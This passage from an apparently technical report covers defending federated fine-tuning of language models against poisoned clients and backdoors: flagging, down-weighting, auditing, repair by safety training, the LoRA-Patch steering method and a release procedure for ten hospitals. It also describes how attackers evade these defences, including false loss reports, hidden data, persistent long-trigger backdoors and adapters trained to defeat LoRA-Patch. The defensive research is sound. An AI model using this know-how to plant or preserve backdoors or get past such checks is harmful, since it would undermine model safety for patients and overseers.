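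The server can instead lower a client's weight, as Safe-FedLLM does with its security factors. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust, a rule that gives each client a trust score based on how well its update agrees with one the server computes from trusted data. FLTrust never gave any of the ten clients a score of zero, yet the attack success rate stayed near zero until all ten were malicious. Honest clients averaged scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. With five clients of each kind and scores of 0.40 and 0.25, the malicious share of the average would fall only from 50% to 38%. That change seems too small to stop an attack, and FLTrust's rescaling of all updates to the same length may have contributed more. The test also used a classification task, so a federation shouldn't assume that a small loss of weight would stop harmful instruction data.

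Lowering a flagged client's weight is easy to reverse, and the reduction can expire. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) keeps the weight low for several rounds, which makes it harder for an attacker to alternate between good and bad behaviour. But its detector relies on the training loss that clients report, and a hostile client could report false but plausible values.

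Excluding a client for a round blocks its update completely. This does little harm to an honest client, but a malicious client can try again in the next round. Exclusion also doesn't undo updates the server has already merged. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, the damage from about five rounds of attack remained after the attackers left.

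Subtracting a flagged client's past updates from the shared adapter may leave some of their effect behind, because the honest clients trained their later updates from adapters that already contained them. It is safer to return to an adapter saved before the client's first suspicious round and repeat the training without that client. The server has to repeat 18 rounds if a flag in round 30 sends it back to the adapter saved after round 12. For this to work, the server has to save the shared adapter every round, which it can do even with secure aggregation.

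Expulsion removes a client's data permanently and is hard to undo once an institution has been accused. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) similarly warns that schemes that reward clients for their contributions can punish honest clients that don't conform. Expelling a hospital also shrinks the group that secure aggregation relies on to hide each member's update.

An on-site audit takes staff time, but it can find the cause of a flag without sending records to the server. A reviewer with permission to read the data examines the suspicious examples and traces where they came from. This works well if the hospital is honest, but a hostile one could show the reviewer a clean dataset. The reviewer should therefore also repeat one round of training from the saved starting adapter, using the data and random seed the hospital says it used. If the result differs from the stored upload by more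 than normal numerical error, the hospital's account is wrong.

| Response | Cost if the client is honest | Remaining risk if the client is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Remove suspicious examples | Some good examples, possibly refusals | The client can skip the filter |
| Lower its weight | Less influence for its patients' data | It still contributes a little each round |
| Exclude it for a round | One round of its data | It can try again |
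| Expel it | All its future data, and its reputation | Its earlier updates remain in the model |
| Audit it on site | Staff time and access to records | It may hide the harmful data |

An audit is realistic for ten hospitals but not for millions of phones. A federation of phones has to rely on giving flagged clients less weight, excluding them temporarily and repairing the shared model.

### Restoring refusals with more training

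The server can repair the shared model without knowing which client damaged it. Ye and colleagues proposed training the final adapter further on a "defence" dataset that contains both normal pairs and harmful requests with safe responses. The normal pairs are there to preserve helpfulness. They tried three sources of data:

- an existing dataset
- pairs generated by another language model
- pairs generated by the damaged model itself

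To generate the data, the server prompts a language model to write harmful and normal instructions. It then asks the same model to answer them, adding a safety reminder to the harmful ones. The damaged model can do this because it retains some ability to refuse, which the reminder brings out.

Each repair used 1,000 examples and 500 training steps. In the table, the safety rate is the percentage of responses that MD-Judge judged safe. Helpfulness is the first-turn score on MT-Bench, a set of general questions whose answers a language model marks out of ten. The malicious clients held BeaverTails data.

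| Model | LMSYS-Chat, safety | LMSYS-Chat, helpfulness | WildChat, safety | WildChat, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.15 | 4.19 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| Attack, no repair | 25.96 | 4.14 | 12.31 | 4.54 |
| Existing data | 44.23 | 4.11 | 17.50 | 4.85 |
| Data from another model | 84.23 | 4.23 | 82.12 | 4.33 |
| Data from the model itself | 72.88 | 3.73 | 57.69 | 4.39 |

Data from another model worked best, and raised safety well above the level without an attack. The base model had no safety training and the honest chats contained few refusals, so the repair added safety that the model had never had. Data from the model itself also did well but lowered helpfulness from 4.14 to 3.73 with LMSYS-Chat.

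The size of the improvement depends on the measure. On the cruder test, which searches answers for fixed strings, the LMSYS-Chat model scored 82.88% without an attack, 77.31% after repair with another model's data and 62.69% after repair with its own. The generated requests may also resemble AdvBench's more closely than the existing dataset did, which would favour the generated data. A federation should measure its repair on harmful requests written independently of the repair data.

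Ye and colleagues also applied the repair after each of the six robust aggregation rules that had failed to stop the attack. Safety then ranged from 82.31% to 88.08%, compared with 84.23% when the repair followed plain averaging, so the choice of rule made little difference. In federations of 50 and 100 clients with the same share of malicious clients, the repair raised safety from about 10% to over 80%.

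Safety training can reduce accuracy. In the 2024 experiment in *PEFT-as-an-Attack!* where the attackers left early, the honest clients trained on medical exam questions, and only three clients with safety data took part in the last few rounds. The attack success rate fell to below 10%, but Llama 3.2-3B lost up to 3% of its accuracy on the medical questions and 20% on mathematics problems, which the federation wasn't training on. The safety data were conversations about harmful requests, without the normal pairs that Ye and colleagues mixed in, which may explain part of the loss. MT-Bench may not reveal such a loss, so a hospital should test clinical accuracy directly.

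### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Ye and colleagues tested an attack without a trigger, so their results don't show whether the repair would also remove a backdoor. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the harmful requests in the repair data don't include the trigger. Training on them teaches the model to refuse those requests, but doesn't directly train its response when the trigger is present.

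Li and colleagues describe work on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 in which known backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of safety training, while those with long triggers survived several rounds. Their survey attributes this to how much the trigger changes the model's internal activity. With a short trigger, the activity still mostly reflects the harmful request, so training the model to refuse that request also overwrites the backdoor. A long trigger changes the activity more, so the same training leaves the backdoor intact.

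Further training on clean data can also remove simple backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), it cut the success rate of a simple trigger to 0% on one small model and below 5% on another, but backdoors designed to withstand such training remained effective. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later training could erase a backdoor, leave part of it, preserve it or reroute it. A test that checks only for the original bad output might miss a rerouted backdoor.

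A federation can test its repair by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the shared adapter and running the repair on that copy. For example, the backdoor could make the model output a fixed sentence about the weather whenever a prompt contains a made-up word. If the model still outputs the sentence after the repair, the repair can't be relied on to remove backdoors. If it doesn't, that is evidence only that the repair works on similar backdoors.

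### LoRA-Patch

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, try to suppress backdoors without further training or knowledge of the trigger. Their method leaves the adapter unchanged and alters the model's internal activations during inference. They designed it for adapters that people download, but a server could also apply it to a shared adapter.

1. The defender runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model. At each layer, the program subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction $b$.
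2. The defender repeats this with the adapter attached, which gives a direction $c$.
3. The program takes the part of $c$ that is at right angles to $b$ and scales it to length one. This is $\hat o$.
4. Whenever the model answers a prompt, the program changes the activation $h$ in each of the last eight layers to

$$h' = h + 1.1\,b + 0.6\,\hat o.$$

For example, if $b=(1,0)$ and $c=(0.6,0.8)$, the part of $c$ at right angles to $b$ is $(0,0.8)$, and $\hat o=(0,1)$. Every activation moves by $(1.1,0.6)$. Most of this shift is along $b$, the direction the trusted base model uses for harmful requests, and the rest adjusts for how the adapter has changed that direction.

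Huo and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor, all of which make the model comply with harmful requests. They trained each adapter on mathematics problems and poisoned 5% of the data. The table shows percentages averaged over the five backdoors.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, clean fine-tuning | Attack success, LoRA-Patch | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, LoRA-Patch |
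|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 76.77 | 78.38 | 38.97 | 72.27 | 70.27 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 73.74 | 72.73 | 40.20 | 70.60 | 69.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.18 | 78.59 | 50.11 | 59.68 | 57.40 |

Fine-tuning on clean data had almost no effect here. The run was short, under a minute on Llama 3, so longer training or training on refusals might still work. LoRA-Patch took about 15 seconds to prepare and roughly halved attack success on the two Llama models, but a backdoor that works 40% of the time is still dangerous.

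When Huo and colleagues used general instructions from Alpaca as the harmless prompts instead of mathematics problems, average attack success on Llama 3 fell further, to about 23%. The choice of layers mattered more than the choice of prompts, since the same push in the middle layers reduced accuracy to zero. With adapters trained on commonsense questions, LoRA-Patch was much less effective on two of the three models, and on Mistral attack success fell only from 78.59% to 71.12%.

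An attacker who expects LoRA-Patch can weaken it by training the adapter to keep $c$ close to $b$. Against this attacker, LoRA-Patch reduced attack success by an average of 21.5% of its original level, compared with 55.6% against an ordinary attacker. The training raised one backdoor's success rate after patching from 21.21% to 60.61%.

The method also has no obvious way to stop a backdoor that adds a link to a harmless answer, because pushing the model toward the way it treats harmful requests doesn't remove a link from an answer about bread. The push applies to every prompt, so it might also make the model refuse more harmless questions, which the accuracy tests on mathematics and commonsense questions would hardly reveal.

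### A procedure for ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals all take part in each of 50 rounds of training a shared adapter, and the server can examine each upload, either directly or inside trusted hardware. The procedure below combines the methods with the best evidence, but no one has tested the combination. Its numerical limits are starting points that the hospitals should adjust. The hospitals will probably have to build much of the procedure themselves, since only 3 of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list include a robust aggregation rule such as Krum.

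Before training, the hospitals agree on who may audit whom, and each keeps a copy of the exact data it uses in every round. An independent reviewer confirms each hospital's number of examples so that none can inflate its weight. Each hospital then counts repeated phrases in its responses, runs a safety classifier and groups its examples by gradient. It might use ProtegoFed for the grouping, but a person should look at the flagged examples before deleting any, because no one has tested ProtegoFed on clients with different subjects. The hospital also counts the refusals that remain.

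The server then simulates the whole training run on public medical data, divided by speciality so that the simulated hospitals differ as much as the real ones. It runs the simulation with no attackers, to measure false flags, and also with one and with two attackers. Over 50 rounds there are 500 uploads, so a false positive rate of 2.33% would produce about 12 false flags. If the hospitals can investigate only one, they need a rate of 0.2% or a first response that takes less work than an investigation.

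During training, the server caps the length of every update and saves each upload and each shared adapter. It scores each upload with a classifier, such as Safe-FedLLM's client version, and runs a short prompting test on it for backdoors. It also gives the shared model 520 harmful requests after every round, which takes 26,000 answers over the run. Testing every upload the same way would take 260,000. The server tests individual uploads with harmful requests only if the shared model's safety rate drops.

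The server should compare that rate with both the original model's and the previous round's. When a model answers 95% of 520 requests safely, chance typically moves the result by about one percentage point. If the rate fell by one point per round, each drop would look like noise, but the total after 20 rounds would be 20 points.

After a first flag, the server excludes the update from that round and asks the hospital to recheck its data. A second flag from a different kind of test leads to an audit, and the server excludes the hospital's updates until the audit ends, much as CHORUS stops merging adapters from a suspected neighbour. If the audit finds planted examples, the hospital removes them and rejoins. If it finds that the hospital lied about its data, the other hospitals expel it. In either case, training restarts from the last adapter saved before the harmful data entered.

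| Stage | Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Independent count of examples | Inflated weights | Poisoned examples |
| Before training | Phrase counts, classifier and clustering at each hospital | Openly harmful pairs, and backdoors with a repeated output | Harmless-looking examples, and a hospital that skips the check |
| During rounds | Limit on update length | Oversized updates | Ordinary training on harmful pairs |
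| During rounds | Classifier of adapter updates | Harmful data like that in the rehearsal | New kinds of attack |
| During rounds | Backdoor prompts for each adapter | Backdoors that the test was designed for, such as triggered refusals | Other triggered behaviour |
| During rounds | Harmful requests to the shared model | A general loss of refusals | Backdoors |
| Before release | Safety training | A general loss of refusals, from any cause | Some backdoors |

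Before release, the server saves a copy of the final adapter, then trains the adapter on a mixture of refusals and normal medical pairs. Good performance on ordinary prompts is not enough to approve the result, since the backdoor in the motivating experiment by Dogani and colleagues left normal accuracy stable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found the same pattern in models poisoned during pretraining. Those models' benchmark averages after pretraining were within one point of clean models', and they misbehaved at most 0.06% of the time on prompts without the trigger.

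The release tests therefore need prompts with possible triggers. The hospitals can take these from examples that their filters flagged, from phrases that are common in only one hospital's data, and from the backdoor tests run during training. They should stop the release if any of these measurements fails:

| Measurement | Compared with | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to two sets of harmful requests not used in the repair | The original model | Either rate is more than three points lower |
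| Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as what dose of paracetamol is toxic to a child | The original model | The rate is more than three points higher |
| Clinical accuracy on each hospital's own questions | The adapter before safety training, and the original model | Any hospital's accuracy falls by more than the agreed margin |
| Answers to prompts with each possible trigger | The same prompts without it | The trigger repeatedly causes a change that reviewers can't explain |
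| Safety rate of the shared adapter in each of the last five rounds | The other four rounds | The rates differ by more than chance can explain |
| Flags and audits | – | Any remain unresolved |

The three-point limit follows from the number of prompts. With 520 requests and a safety rate near 95%, chance typically shifts the difference between two models by about 1.4 points, so a gap of more than three points is unlikely to be chance alone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of an attack can vary greatly from round to round, so the test covers the last five rounds instead of relying on a single final score, which can mislead.

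Measuring accuracy separately for each hospital can reveal that the defences excluded a hospital whose data were merely unusual, but it also increases the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent tests each had a 5% chance of failing by accident, at least one would fail about 40% of the time. A hospital whose result falls short should repeat the test on new questions before the release is permanently blocked.

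If none of 300 prompts with a certain phrase produces bad behaviour in the trigger tests, the true rate for that phrase is probably below 1%, but phrases that the hospitals haven't tested could still trigger bad behaviour.

When a measurement stops the release, the hospitals should run the failed test on the saved adapters to find the round in which the problem began, then examine the uploads from that round. After repeating the training without the harmful data, they should test the new model on prompts they haven't used before. Just adding safety training until the model passes isn't enough, because the model may learn to pass those particular tests while the cause remains.
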